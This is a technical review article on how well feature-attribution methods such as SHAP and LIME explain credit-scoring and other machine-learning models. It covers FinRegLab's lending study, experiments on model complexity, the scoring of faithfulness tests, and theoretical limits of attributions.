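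The data had 652 features, including added flags for missing and extreme values. The two complex models used all of them, while the two simple models used 44 that the researchers selected with Lasso. XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient boosting, built 1,000 trees up to nine splits deep.

| Model | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
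| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random person who defaulted than to a random person who did not. Guessing would score 0.5. The XGBoost model would correctly order about 871 of 1,000 such pairs, and the logistic model about 820. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), tree ensembles have also outperformed neural networks in a decade of credit-scoring benchmarks, with a noticeable but not overwhelming lead over logistic regression. Modest gains can still matter across a whole market. FinRegLab calculated in its *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem Factsheet* (2025) that if lenders judged 4 percent more borrowers creditworthy, they would open about two million more credit card accounts, based on the number opened in 2023.

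"Simple" and "complex" are relative here. Blattner and colleagues thought their logistic model was probably more complex than the models lenders were replacing with machine learning.

They randomly selected 3,000 people whom the XGBoost model rated more than 10 percent likely to default, and used 10 percent as the cut-off for every model. Five companies and the research team then supplied four reasons for each refusal, as is typical in US notices. This produced nine sets of reasons, six from SHAP and three from LIME.

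The tools also differed in how they ranked features. Four of the SHAP tools ranked them by signed value, so they picked the features that raised the risk most. The other two SHAP tools and two of the three LIME tools ranked features by the size of the value and ignored its sign. If a low total debt had lowered the refused applicant's risk score by 4 points, for example, a tool that ignored the sign would list it as the main reason for the refusal, although it had helped the applicant.

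### Two tests of the stated reasons

Nobody knew the true reasons for these refusals, so the researchers used two tests that could only compare the tools with one another and with simple benchmarks, such as features picked at random.

The *nearest-neighbour test* finds the other real applicant whose values on the four named features are closest to the refused applicant's, and checks whether the model would approve that person. If the four features account for the refusal, the model should refuse the neighbour too, so a low share of approved neighbours is a good result.

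The *perturbation test* changes the four named features in the applicant's favour and records how far the predicted probability of default falls. Numerical features move by one standard deviation, within the range found in the data. The fall should be larger than the fall from changing either four random features or the four features most closely correlated with the named ones.

The two small models from the worked example show how these tests can give conflicting results. Suppose an explanation is limited to two problems, and each problem occurs independently in half of all applicants.

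| Problems named | Matching applicants approved, additive model | Matching applicants approved, interacting model | Fall in score if both are corrected, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 25% | 75% | 5.5 |
| History and utilisation | 25% | 25% | 4 |

The delinquency and the inquiries have the largest Shapley values in both models. Yet the interacting model approves three-quarters of applicants with both problems, because it rejects them only if they also have a short credit history and high utilisation. For that model, history and utilisation score higher on the neighbour test, while the delinquency and the inquiries score higher on the perturbation test.

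The tests also treat correlated features differently. Suppose that recent new accounts and many inquiries always appear together, but the model does not use the new accounts. An explanation that named the new accounts instead of the inquiries would do equally well in the neighbour test, because the same people would match. In the perturbation test, however, changing the new accounts would not affect the decision. A good result in the neighbour test therefore shows only that the named features identify people whom the model refuses, not that the model used those features. But the neighbour test uses only real applicants, while the perturbation test can create impossible credit files.

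### SHAP held up better than LIME

These are the average shares of neighbours that the models approved:

| Source of the four features | Complex models | Logistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Signed SHAP | 4% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% |
| Random choice | 33% | 27% |

On the complex models, signed SHAP cut the share of approved neighbours by 88 percent compared with random features, while LIME cut it by only 15 percent. On the logistic model, signed SHAP cut it by 67 percent and LIME by 33 percent. LIME's worst result on the complex models, 42 percent, was worse than choosing features at random.

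Signed SHAP may have looked slightly better on complex models because of how the researchers chose the applicants. The XGBoost model had refused all 3,000, but the logistic model might have approved some of them, and for those applicants, approved neighbours would not indicate a bad explanation.

LIME's poor results may also be partly due to how the tools ranked features. The two SHAP tools that ignored the sign also did badly on the complex models, with 15 to 24 percent of neighbours approved, and the best LIME tool, at 20 percent, fell within that range. The published averages don't separate out the one LIME tool that used signs, so it is unclear how much of the gap between signed SHAP and LIME comes from the methods themselves. On the logistic model, however, one of the SHAP tools that ignored the sign had the best result of all nine.

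The perturbation test gave a more mixed picture:

| Source of the four features | Change in default probability, complex | Newly approved, complex | Change in default probability, logistic | Newly approved, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed SHAP | −4 points | 13% | −7 points | 9% |
| LIME | +1 point | 3% | −12 points | 16% |
| Random choice | 0 | 2% | +1 point | 2% |

LIME beat random features in 56 percent of comparisons on complex models and in every comparison on the logistic model. The 56 percent comes from only a handful of comparisons because there were only three LIME tools. On the logistic model, LIME's features moved the prediction further than signed SHAP's did. Blattner and colleagues suggest this may be because LIME uses a linear approximation, which suits logistic regression.

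When a supposedly favourable change raises the predicted risk, the explanation tool may have given the wrong direction for the feature's effect. But many of the 652 features were yes-or-no, and the main version of the test flips these whether that raises or lowers the risk. A second version, which skipped unfavourable changes, gave broadly similar results.

Signed SHAP also passed a harder check on the complex models. Its features always moved the predictions more than their closest correlates did, while LIME's did so in 56 percent of comparisons. The effects were still small, with an average change of about a sixth of the standard deviation of the predictions for the 3,000 applicants. Four features seldom affect the prediction much in a model with hundreds, and some applicants were far above the cut-off to begin with.

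FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary of the project for policymakers, reports that the gap between good and poor tools was widest on complex models. The choice of tool therefore matters less for a lender with a simple model. Commercial tools did no better overall than open-source ones.

### Different tools, different reasons

The researchers also compared the four reasons each of two tools gave for the same refusal and counted how many matched. They then sorted the features into 14 groups, such as loan balance, credit utilisation and severe delinquency, and counted again.

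| Reasons in common, out of four | Logistic model | Complex models |
|---|---|---|
| Signed SHAP, separate features | 2.38 | 1.79 |
| Signed SHAP, 14 groups | 2.71 | 2.25 |
| LIME, separate features | 1.14 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 14 groups | 2.64 | 1.51 |

Agreement was lower on the complex models, partly because they had more features, which makes overlap by chance less likely. Two random lists of four features would share 0.36 features on average if the model had 44, and only 0.02 if it had 652. The LIME tools agreed about 3 times as often as chance on the logistic model and about 13 times as often on the complex ones.

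Many of the 652 features also carried nearly the same information. When one company prepared the data for its own XGBoost model, it removed 152 duplicates. If two tools name different copies of the same feature, a strict count treats this as a disagreement, although the applicant would learn the same thing from either. A complex model might also have separate features for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, where a simpler model has one. Grouping combines these features, and lenders already do something similar when they translate features into the broader reasons printed on a notice.

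Near-duplicate features did not fully explain why LIME tools disagreed. The researchers measured the correlation between features in the same position on two lists, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the complex models, the average was 13 for LIME, lower than the 17 for random pairs of features, and 45 for signed SHAP.

Blattner and colleagues conclude that most disagreements among the best tools on complex models disappear once related features are taken into account. Of the counts that group features, only the coarsest supports this. When every feature was sorted into one of four loan-product categories, agreement between signed SHAP tools rose to 3.10 out of four reasons, but with so few categories, much of that agreement is automatic. With 14 groups, the tools still differed on 1.75 of the four reasons, down from 2.21. Grouping also raised agreement on the logistic model, so the gap between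 the two kinds of model narrowed only from 0.59 to 0.46.

The study could not assess the notices that refused applicants would read. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide some feature names from the companies, so the companies could not translate those features into the wording of a notice. A tool that picked good features might still have led to a vague or misleading notice, and two tools that picked different features might have led to the same notice.

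Reasons also varied between models. With signed SHAP, the XGBoost model and the larger network shared 30 percent of their reasons for the same applicant. The logistic model and the small network used the same 44 features but shared only 7 percent, slightly less than the 9 percent expected from two random lists. The explanations could still be correct, since two models can learn different patterns from the same data. But an applicant refused by two lenders that hold the same records on them could receive almost entirely different reasons from each.

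### A path to approval within a year

In a second task, the researchers asked the companies to find a realistic way for each applicant to gain approval within 12 months, ideally with no more than four changes. US law does not require this. The researchers told the companies which features could change in that time, in which direction, and usually by how much.

Two of the companies started from the features with the largest SHAP values and tried changing them by different amounts. Another looked for a cluster of approved applicants whom the refused person could most easily come to resemble. The remaining two used automated searches for counterfactuals.

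| Model | Average changes per applicant | Applicants approved | Changes outside the range seen in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

The averages combine very different results. For the XGBoost model, one tool reached approval for 98 percent of applicants, but it changed an average of 235 features per applicant, more than anyone could act on. Another kept to four changes but succeeded for only 7 percent. Even for the logistic model, the tool that got everyone approved with four changes did so partly by proposing unrealistic ones. Of its proposed changes, 52 percent were outside the range seen in the data.

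These figures show what the tools achieved. The researchers did not determine the smallest change that would have worked for each applicant, so easier changes may have existed. Approximate searches can recommend far more change than necessary, as Khouna and colleagues found for tree ensembles.

Four of the companies also built their own models, ranging from one with 20 features to an ensemble with 1,306. For three of the five models in this test, proposals averaging three or four changes won approval for 27 to 33 percent of applicants, and for two of those three, almost all the changes were realistic. To protect the companies, the researchers did not reveal which model produced which result, so readers cannot tell whether the simpler models did better.

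For between a quarter and just over a third of applicants, depending on the model, a company's proposed path shared no features with the four reasons for refusal that the same company had given. The paths that two companies proposed for the same applicant usually shared no features either.

Realistic changes could also have side effects that the test did not count. For example, the researchers say an applicant might pay down a credit card with a personal loan, which could cancel out much of the improvement. They warn against reading the results as an argument for simple models, because a model with few features leaves out many ways people can improve their finances. That is a fair point about the applicant's life, but a refused applicant still has to satisfy the lender's model.

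### Explaining differences between groups

The tools also had to identify the features behind differences in approval rates between groups. The researchers measured these differences with the *adverse impact ratio*, the approval rate for Black and Hispanic applicants divided by the rate for non-Hispanic white applicants. They reweighted the data so that a feature named by a tool had the same distribution in both groups, and measured how much the ratio rose.

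Equalising the top three features raised the ratio by an average of 0.24 for the XGBoost model, compared with 0.10 for three random features. For the logistic model, the figures were 0.33 and 0.25. The tools therefore beat random choice by a wider margin on the complex model, partly because any three features out of 44 are likely to matter.

LIME did much better here than it had on individual refusals. When the researchers equalised one feature at a time, the LIME-based tool and one that used another measure of importance raised the ratio by 0.16 to 0.18, about as much as the SHAP-based tools. This may be because errors in LIME's individual explanations partly cancel out over thousands of applicants. If so, a tool that describes a model's overall behaviour well could still give a particular applicant the wrong reasons.

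### Many features or a complicated structure?

The complex models, XGBoost and the larger network, had both a more flexible structure than logistic regression and about 15 times as many features. The small network could have helped to separate the effects of these two differences, because it used the same 44 features as the logistic model, but the published results of the neighbour and perturbation tests don't include it.

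In the path-to-approval results, the share of applicants approved fell from 80 percent with logistic regression to 66 percent with the small network and 27 percent with the larger network, which also had two hidden layers. This suggests that the number of features mattered more than the type of model. The evidence is weak, though, because five sets of proposals covered the logistic model and only four covered each network, and a 10 percent cut-off is stricter for some models than for others.

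A large number of features is also a plausible cause of LIME's poor results. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that LIME's linear surrogate works less well with many features, as Visani and colleagues had also found. But LIME sometimes does better than SHAP on complex models. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) gives LIME a higher combined score than SHAP on a neural network, though a lower one on two tree ensembles.

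Blattner and colleagues did not measure how strongly the features interacted. A large ensemble can be almost additive, as Molnar and colleagues found with their bicycle rental data, so the XGBoost model may have been an easier test than its size suggests. Each of the four reasons also named a single feature. In FinRegLab's example of a model, late mortgage payments signal much more risk on a balance of $200,000 than on one of $50,000. A list could name both the late payments and the balance without showing that their combination matters, and neither test would have detected the omission.

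FinRegLab's next project focused on accuracy and access to credit. For later phases, FinRegLab planned to build models with alternative techniques and compare them with the original set, as another way to address concerns about explainability.

The 2023 study also left open whether the quality of the reasons depends on which approved borrowers are used for comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov later found in a simulation that this choice can change the leading reason for a refusal. Signed SHAP's good results therefore don't establish which reasons a lender should report, even when the lender has chosen the best tool for its model.

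## What do other experiments show as models grow more complex?

LIME's explanations were worse on complex credit models in the FinRegLab results, but those results don't show whether the cause was extra features or a more flexible structure. Other experiments, mostly outside lending, vary the depth, size or type of a model more deliberately. In some, explanations get worse as models grow. In others they change little, and in one they improve.

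### Deeper networks

LIME's linear surrogate should fit poorly if the model it imitates bends sharply near the case. To test this, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* trains neural networks with increasing numbers of hidden layers (those between the inputs and the output). It then fits three surrogates to each network: LIME's linear model, an ordinary decision tree, and a neural decision tree, which replaces a tree's yes-or-no decisions with gradual ones. With three or more hidden layers, the linear surrogate's R² often fell below 0.2 and sometimes approached zero. The ordinary tree's fit levelled off or declined after two or three layers, while the neural tree's fit stayed good.

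The main experiment, on a network with four hidden layers, gives a milder picture. These are the average R² values:

| Dataset | Features | Linear | Tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| California house prices | 8 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Wine | 13 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Forest cover | 54 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
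| Iris flowers | 4 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Ames house prices | 80 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

None of the linear fits is below 0.2, two are close to 0.9, and on the Ames data the linear surrogate beats the neural tree. Depth limits how complicated a function a network can learn, but a deep network may still learn a nearly linear one. The number of features doesn't explain the pattern either, since the linear surrogate did well with 80 features in Ames and badly with 8 in California.

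LIME's settings may account for some of the poor fits. A variant called GLIME keeps the linear surrogate but builds the closeness weights into how it samples the altered copies. On the breast cancer data, this raised R² from 0.53 to 0.83, slightly above the neural tree's score.

Stable explanations could still fit badly, as in Patel's tests on census data. On the California data, LIME's explanations were almost identical from run to run.

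### Forests, boosted trees and a small network

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* compares SHAP and LIME on a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network with three hidden layers. All three were trained on the same 253 records about food security in the regions of Madagascar, with 83 features. To score stability, the audit added a little random noise to the inputs and compared the explanations before and after, where a score of 1 means no change. It also replaced each method's top-ranked features with their average values and recorded how much the prediction changed.

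| Model | Stability, SHAP | Stability, LIME | Change after removing top three, SHAP | Change after removing top three, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.70 | 14.2% | 12.5% |
| XGBoost | 0.98 | 0.66 | 38.0% | 37.8% |
| Neural network | 0.69 | 0.74 | 16.1% | 1.6% |

SHAP was much less stable on the network than on the trees. But the explanation method also differed, because the audit used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP, which has sampling noise, for the network.

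The last two columns come from a score that the paper calls fidelity, which is 1 minus the relative change in the prediction when features are removed. A score near 1 therefore means that removing the features made almost no difference, but the paper takes it as a sign that the features matter. It treats LIME's score of 0.984 for its top three features on the network as nearly perfect, although removing those features changed the prediction by only 1.6 percent.

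The mistake affects the overall comparison. The audit averages stability and fidelity into a "trust score", which on the network is 0.81 for LIME and 0.73 for SHAP. If larger changes raise an explanation's score instead, SHAP scores higher than LIME on all three models, though only by 0.47 to 0.43 on the network.

For XGBoost, removing three features changed the prediction as much as removing 82. The paper attributes this to overconfidence in the model, but it would also happen if the model relied on only a few features and both methods found them.

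The researchers also trained a simpler version of each model, for example with shallower trees. SHAP's stability rose from 0.90 to 0.92 on the forest and from 0.69 to 0.75 on the network, but fell from 0.98 to 0.96 on XGBoost. These differences are small for an audit of 30 cases, so they are weak evidence that simpler models have more stable explanations.

### Larger language models

*The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024) compared DeBERTa language models of four sizes, from 22 million to 304 million parameters (adjustable weights). Leading models in 2024 had billions. The DeBERTa models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither on two datasets, MNLI and e-SNLI, and answered commonsense questions with five options on a third, CoS-e.

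The researchers used LIME to explain 100 answers per model on each dataset. They measured the comprehensiveness of LIME's top-ranked words, using the probability of the model's answer as the score. They also measured how much those words overlapped with words people highlighted, by dividing the number of words in both sets by the number in at least one.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, smallest → largest | Overlap with people, smallest → largest | Accuracy, smallest → largest |
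|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.785 → 0.823 | no highlights | 87.8% → 90.2% |
| e-SNLI | 0.726 → 0.778 | 0.282 → 0.256 | 92.0% → 93.2% |
| CoS-e | 0.304 → 0.391 | 0.233 → 0.230 | 33.1% → 37.8% |

Comprehensiveness rose on all three datasets, though only the increase on CoS-e is clearly larger than the sampling error. The larger models gave better answers, but their explanations overlapped no more with people's highlights. Heyen and colleagues infer from this that LIME's explanations partly fail to reflect what happens inside the models.

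That conclusion doesn't follow, because overlap with people measures plausibility, not faithfulness, a distinction the paper itself draws. A larger model might get more answers right by using words that people ignore, and a faithful explanation would then have low overlap.

There was also little improvement in accuracy for the overlap to reflect. On e-SNLI, accuracy rose by only 1.2 percentage points. On CoS-e, even the largest model got 62 percent of the questions wrong. LIME explained whichever answer the model chose, but people had highlighted the words that mattered for the correct answer, so a faithful explanation of a wrong answer would not necessarily match their highlights.

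The rise in comprehensiveness is not clear evidence of better explanations either. A probability can't fall by more than its starting value, so a more confident model's probability has further to fall. The score also depends on the task. Removing words from two unrelated sentences often leaves them unrelated, no matter how well LIME has identified the important words, and such pairs did score lower.

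### Harder data or larger networks?

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, varied the model and the data separately. They first needed a test they could trust, because in ordinary deletion tests, deleting random parts of the input often lowered the model's score more than deleting the parts an explanation ranked highest. For one network that judged whether code had a security flaw, deleting the 20 percent of words that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the score by 72 percent, but deleting a random 20 percent lowered it by 88 percent.

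The tests worked on handwritten digits but failed on more complex pictures, probably because the altered pictures looked unlike anything in the training data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a detector flagged 10 percent of the original test images as unusual and 64 percent of the images with features deleted.

He and colleagues therefore designed tests in which they know how the explanation should change. In the first, they gradually train a network to give a chosen label to any picture with a small white square in the corner. As the network learns to rely on the square, a faithful explanation should increasingly highlight it. The score is the correlation between the network's reliance on the square and how strongly the explanation highlights it. In the second test, they keep the network fixed and gradually reveal the square. In the third, they use no square and check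 whether explanations stabilize as ordinary training does.

In one set of experiments, He and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10, with between 2.3 million and 23.5 million parameters but nearly the same accuracy (94.5 to 95.2 percent). A version of integrated gradients that averages over noisy copies of the picture did well on all four, as did occlusion, which covers one patch of the picture at a time. They also trained one type of network on three sets of pictures, and found that LIME and Kernel SHAP became less faithful as the pictures became more complex. They conclude that the complexity of the data matters more than that of the model.

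In a credit model, however, one part of what they call data complexity, the number of inputs, would count as model complexity. Each handwritten digit has 1,024 input values, each CIFAR-10 photograph 3,072, and each picture in the hardest set, Tiny ImageNet, about 150,000. The result fits the suspicion that LIME struggles with many features. The network's accuracy also dropped from 98 percent on the digits to 65.5 percent on Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 comparison included no simple model, because all four networks were large image classifiers.

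Success on images also may not carry over to credit files. Integrated gradients did well on most of the datasets but poorly on a detector of malicious PDF files. The detector's input is a set of 135 yes-or-no features, which is more like a loan application than a photograph is.

Experiments on tabular data also suggest that how well SHAP explains a model depends far more on the dataset than on which of several good models is used. For many models with similar accuracy, Spieker and colleagues measured the rank correlation between SHAP's ordering of the features and the effects of changing them. The models' average correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.66 on California house prices and from 0.20 to 0.35 on wine quality.

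Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, after training logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost on 32 datasets. They grouped the models by predictive performance rather than by type, so their results can't separate simple models from complex ones. For cases that all three models got right, Kernel SHAP's average faithfulness, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.57 in the worst-performing group and 0.28 in the best. LIME's ranged from −0.08 to 0.28 with no clear trend. But each group drew on different datasets, and both methods used only 200 altered copies per explanation, which is very few for datasets with up to 1,776 features.

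A third method, feature ablation, replaces one feature at a time with its average value. It scored above 0.8 in every group, but Pereira and colleagues point out that the test works much like the method.

*Evolving Explanations* (2026) isolates the effect of the size of a model's structure, though only in very small models. It examines how rich a written explanation must be to faithfully convey a formula that a program has fitted to data. The formulas have 3 to 17 nodes (roughly, their numbers, variables and operations). Larger formulas needed slightly richer explanations, but the correlation was only 0.28, so size accounted for about 8 percent of the variation. How well a formula fitted the data mattered little. On one dataset, where R² was as low as 0.12, 90 percent of attempts still produced a faithful explanation.

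### Do some groups get worse explanations?

An explanation method can work well on average but poorly for some people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how often LIME's surrogate gave the same yes-or-no decision as the model, then compared the rates for different groups.

| Prediction | Groups | Gap, logistic regression | Gap, neural network |
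|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | sex | 2.4 points | 20.6 points |
| Passing the bar exam | race | 1.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Death in intensive care | sex | 1.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Reoffending | race | 0.3 points | 2.4 points |

The gap was wider for the network on all four datasets, but by very different amounts. But when measured by the surrogate's average error instead of its yes-or-no decisions, the gap on the income data is smaller for the network (0.8 points) than for logistic regression (1.9). This may be because more people in one group were close to the cut-off, where even a small error flips the decision.

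SHAP had no gaps between groups when it used every feature, because its contributions always add up to the model's output, even if individual contributions are wrong. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to fewer features, as a credit notice would, gaps appeared for SHAP and widened for LIME. The minority group did not always have the worst explanations.

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used simulated data to look for causes of gaps in explanation quality between groups. They varied one problem at a time, such as having few records from one group or leaving out a relevant feature. The largest gaps appeared when a feature was related to the outcome differently in each group. In lending, for example, frequent job changes might signal risk in one group but not in another.

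With a strong difference of this kind, the gap between groups in how well LIME imitated the model was 27.6 points for a network that was not given each person's group and 5.9 points for one that was. For logistic regression, the gap was below 0.6 points either way. A linear surrogate suits logistic regression well, even where the regression has not learned how the groups differ. A small gap therefore means LIME imitates the model about equally well for both groups, but the model itself may be much less accurate for one of them. In the simulation, the accuracy gap between the groups widened for both logistic regression and the network.

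The difference between the two kinds of model was much smaller on real census data. When the models did not use sex as a feature, Mhasawade and colleagues found a gap between men and women of 6.7 points for the network and 4.6 for logistic regression. Balagopalan and colleagues had found gaps of 20.6 and 2.4 points, respectively, on a version of the same dataset. Giving the models information about sex slightly widened the gaps, whereas in the simulation it had sharply narrowed the network's gap.

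Balagopalan and colleagues fitted LIME's surrogates twice, the second time giving extra weight to the copies that the first surrogates got wrong. This reduced the network's gaps on three of the four datasets but did not eliminate them.

### Why scores from different models can't be compared directly

Many faithfulness tests remove features in the order an explanation gives, record how far the score has fallen in total after each step, and average these falls. A higher average is supposed to mean a better explanation. SHAP ranks the refused applicant's features in the same order under both small models: delinquency, inquiries, history, utilisation.

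| | Additive model | Interacting model |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall after each correction | 3, 5.5, 7.5, 9.5 | 3, 5.5, 9.5, 9.5 |
| Average fall | 6.375 | 6.875 |
| Average for the worst possible order | 5.5 | 6 |
| Average for the best possible order | 6.375 | 7.5 |
| Position between worst and best | 100% | 58% |

SHAP's order is the best possible one for the additive model, but only a little better than halfway between worst and best for the interacting model. The average score still makes the explanation seem better for the interacting model. It is higher there because correcting the short history alone removes the whole joint effect of history and utilisation. The score therefore reflects how the model responds to deletion as well as how good the explanation is.

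Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, propose the correction in the last row:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

They show that the problem doesn't require interactions. Suppose two linear models each compute a weighted sum of four yes-or-no features, and both output 1 when all four are present. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The weights explain both outputs perfectly, but they score 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, which gets most of its output from a single feature. Explanations of a model that spreads its reliance over many features will tend to score worse, however good they are.

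In practice, the highest possible score also varies widely between models. On one dataset of short texts, it averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compared models without adjusting for this limit, and they report that adjusting for it can change which model appears to have the most faithful explanations.

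Finding the exact limits requires trying every order in which the features can be removed. There are 24 orders for four features but more than 10¹⁸ for 20, so for longer inputs the researchers use a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step.

Heyen and colleagues didn't make this correction, so the higher comprehensiveness of their larger models could come from better explanations, a different response to missing words, or both.

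### What would a clean experiment hold fixed?

The experiments also disagree because they test different things. One made models more complex by adding layers, another by adding parameters, and a third by using a different type of model. Their measures differ too. LIME's linear model can fit a network poorly and still rank the right features highest, so R² can fall even when LIME does well in a deletion test.

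None of these experiments measured how strongly features interacted in the trained models. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) illustrates why that matters. It turns a method's explanations into a new predictor, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and compares that predictor with the original model. Such a predictor cannot represent interactions, so an explanation that reveals them scores no better for doing so. On the paper's datasets, the rebuilt predictors still came close to the opaque model, which seems to show that the explanations lost little. But the opaque model may have had few interactions to reveal, since an additive model fitted directly to the data had an AUC of 0.900, compared with 0.917 for the opaque model.

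A clean experiment would change one kind of complexity at a time. To study interactions, researchers would train models of similar size on the same features, measure the interactions in each model, and explain the same cases for all of them. They would use the same explanation method and reference cases throughout, with enough altered copies that sampling noise isn't mistaken for an effect of complexity. They would also compare each score with that model's own limits and with the score of a random explanation.

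The models should also have similar accuracy, as the four CIFAR-10 networks did. Otherwise, their explanations could differ because one model learned the data badly. This is hard to arrange with real data, because if interactions help predict who defaults, a model without them will usually be less accurate. Simulated data would let researchers control how much the interactions matter, but they would have to check whether real credit models behave the same way.

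## Why would complexity make a model harder to explain?

Experiments on trained models usually change several kinds of complexity at once, but a mathematical proof can isolate one. Theorists have found three obstacles: a short explanation may be unable to describe what the model does, a simple surrogate may fit the model badly, and the best explanation may take too long to compute.

### What one number per feature can hold

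Any model's score can be written as a sum of parts, with one part for each feature, each pair of features, each group of three, and so on. A model that needs only small groups is called a *generalised additive model*, and its order is the size of the largest group it needs. In the worked example, the additive model has order 1 and the interacting model has order 2.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, showed that a feature's Shapley value collects every part that involves the feature, after dividing each part equally among its members:

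φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

The term fᵢ is the effect of feature *i* alone, fᵢⱼ is its joint effect with feature *j*, and so on. The two small models get identical Shapley values because half of a joint effect of 4 equals an individual effect of 2. A feature can even have a Shapley value of zero when it has two strong interactions, if one adds 4 points and the other subtracts 4.

They also proved that an explanation listing joint effects for groups of up to *n* features gives every part of the model exactly, provided the model's order is no higher than *n*. Ordinary Shapley values are the case *n* = 1, so they fully describe an additive model, however nonlinear each feature's effect is. The proof covers independent replacement even when features are correlated, but for conditional replacement the features must be independent.

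A reader could work out the scores of all 16 possible files from the additive model's explanation of the refused applicant if the features are on/off and there is a single reference profile. When features are continuous, one explanation gives only the height of each curve at one applicant's values. Bordt and von Luxburg plotted Kernel SHAP values for many people scored by an additive model, and the points lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

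### How long would a complete explanation be?

The number of possible entries depends on the number of features and how large a group the explanation includes. The last column uses the number of features in FinRegLab's complex credit models.

| Largest group included | 4 features | 20 features | 652 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 4 | 20 | 652 |
| Pairs | 10 | 210 | 212,878 |
| Groups of three | 14 | 1,350 | 46 million |
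| All groups | 15 | 1,048,575 | about 10¹⁹⁶ |

These are upper limits, because the entry for a group of features that doesn't interact is zero. Explaining the interacting model relative to the clean reference profile takes only three numbers, one for history and utilisation together. Relative to the average of all 16 files, it takes five, because history and utilisation then have individual effects too. The model's size matters less. An ensemble of 1,000 trees that each split only once is purely additive, so one number per feature is enough.

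High-order effects are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover artificial checkerboard patterns, in which the output depends on several features jointly. They could measure the joint effect of three features precisely if they used enough samples. With seven features, they could detect the effect but not measure it precisely with a practical number of samples. Using too few samples produced false effects for smaller groups of features.

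Some kinds of explanation still work when a model relies on strong interactions between features. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier decides by looking at the most similar past cases, so anyone can explain its decision by showing those cases, even though it relied on very high-order interactions in Bordt and von Luxburg's tests. It also tended to be less accurate than an additive model in those tests, so more interaction does not necessarily bring more accuracy.

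### Questions that attributions cannot answer

Suppose a lender scores applicants on credit utilisation alone. The reference applicant has 20 percent utilisation and scores 0, and the refused applicant has 80 percent and scores 2, so utilisation contributes 2 points. In one model, the score rises steadily between these two levels, while in another it climbs to 3 at 60 percent and then falls. If the refused applicant pays the balance down to 70 percent, the score drops to about 1.7 in the first model but rises to 2.5 in the second. The contribution of 2 is correct in both models, but the applicant can't tell from it whether paying down the balance would lower or raise the score.

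In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this for attribution methods with two properties. First, the contributions add up to the difference between the case's output and the average reference output. Second, in an additive model, each feature gets the contribution it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

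The theorem concerns questions about what happens when a feature changes within a small range around the case. Bilodeau and colleagues apply it to two of them:

- *Recourse*: would increasing the feature raise the output more than decreasing it?
- *Spurious features*: does the output respond to the feature at all?

Let *sensitivity* be the rate of correct answers that a decision rule can guarantee for every model in which the output falls, and *specificity* the rate it can guarantee for every model in which the output rises. For any rule based only on the attributions,

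specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 50 percent on both falling and rising models. A rule that guarantees 80 percent on falling models can guarantee at most 20 percent on rising ones.

The proof assumes that the feature varies over a range and that the reference group includes some values outside the small range around the case. It also requires a class of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't. The proof adjusts the model far from the case to give the attribution any desired value, without changing the model's behaviour near the case.

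A model can be hard to explain even without interactions between features. The utilisation example has only one feature, so both of its models are additive, and Shapley values "recover" them in Bordt and von Luxburg's sense. But the values give the height of the curve at 80 percent, while the applicant needs its slope.

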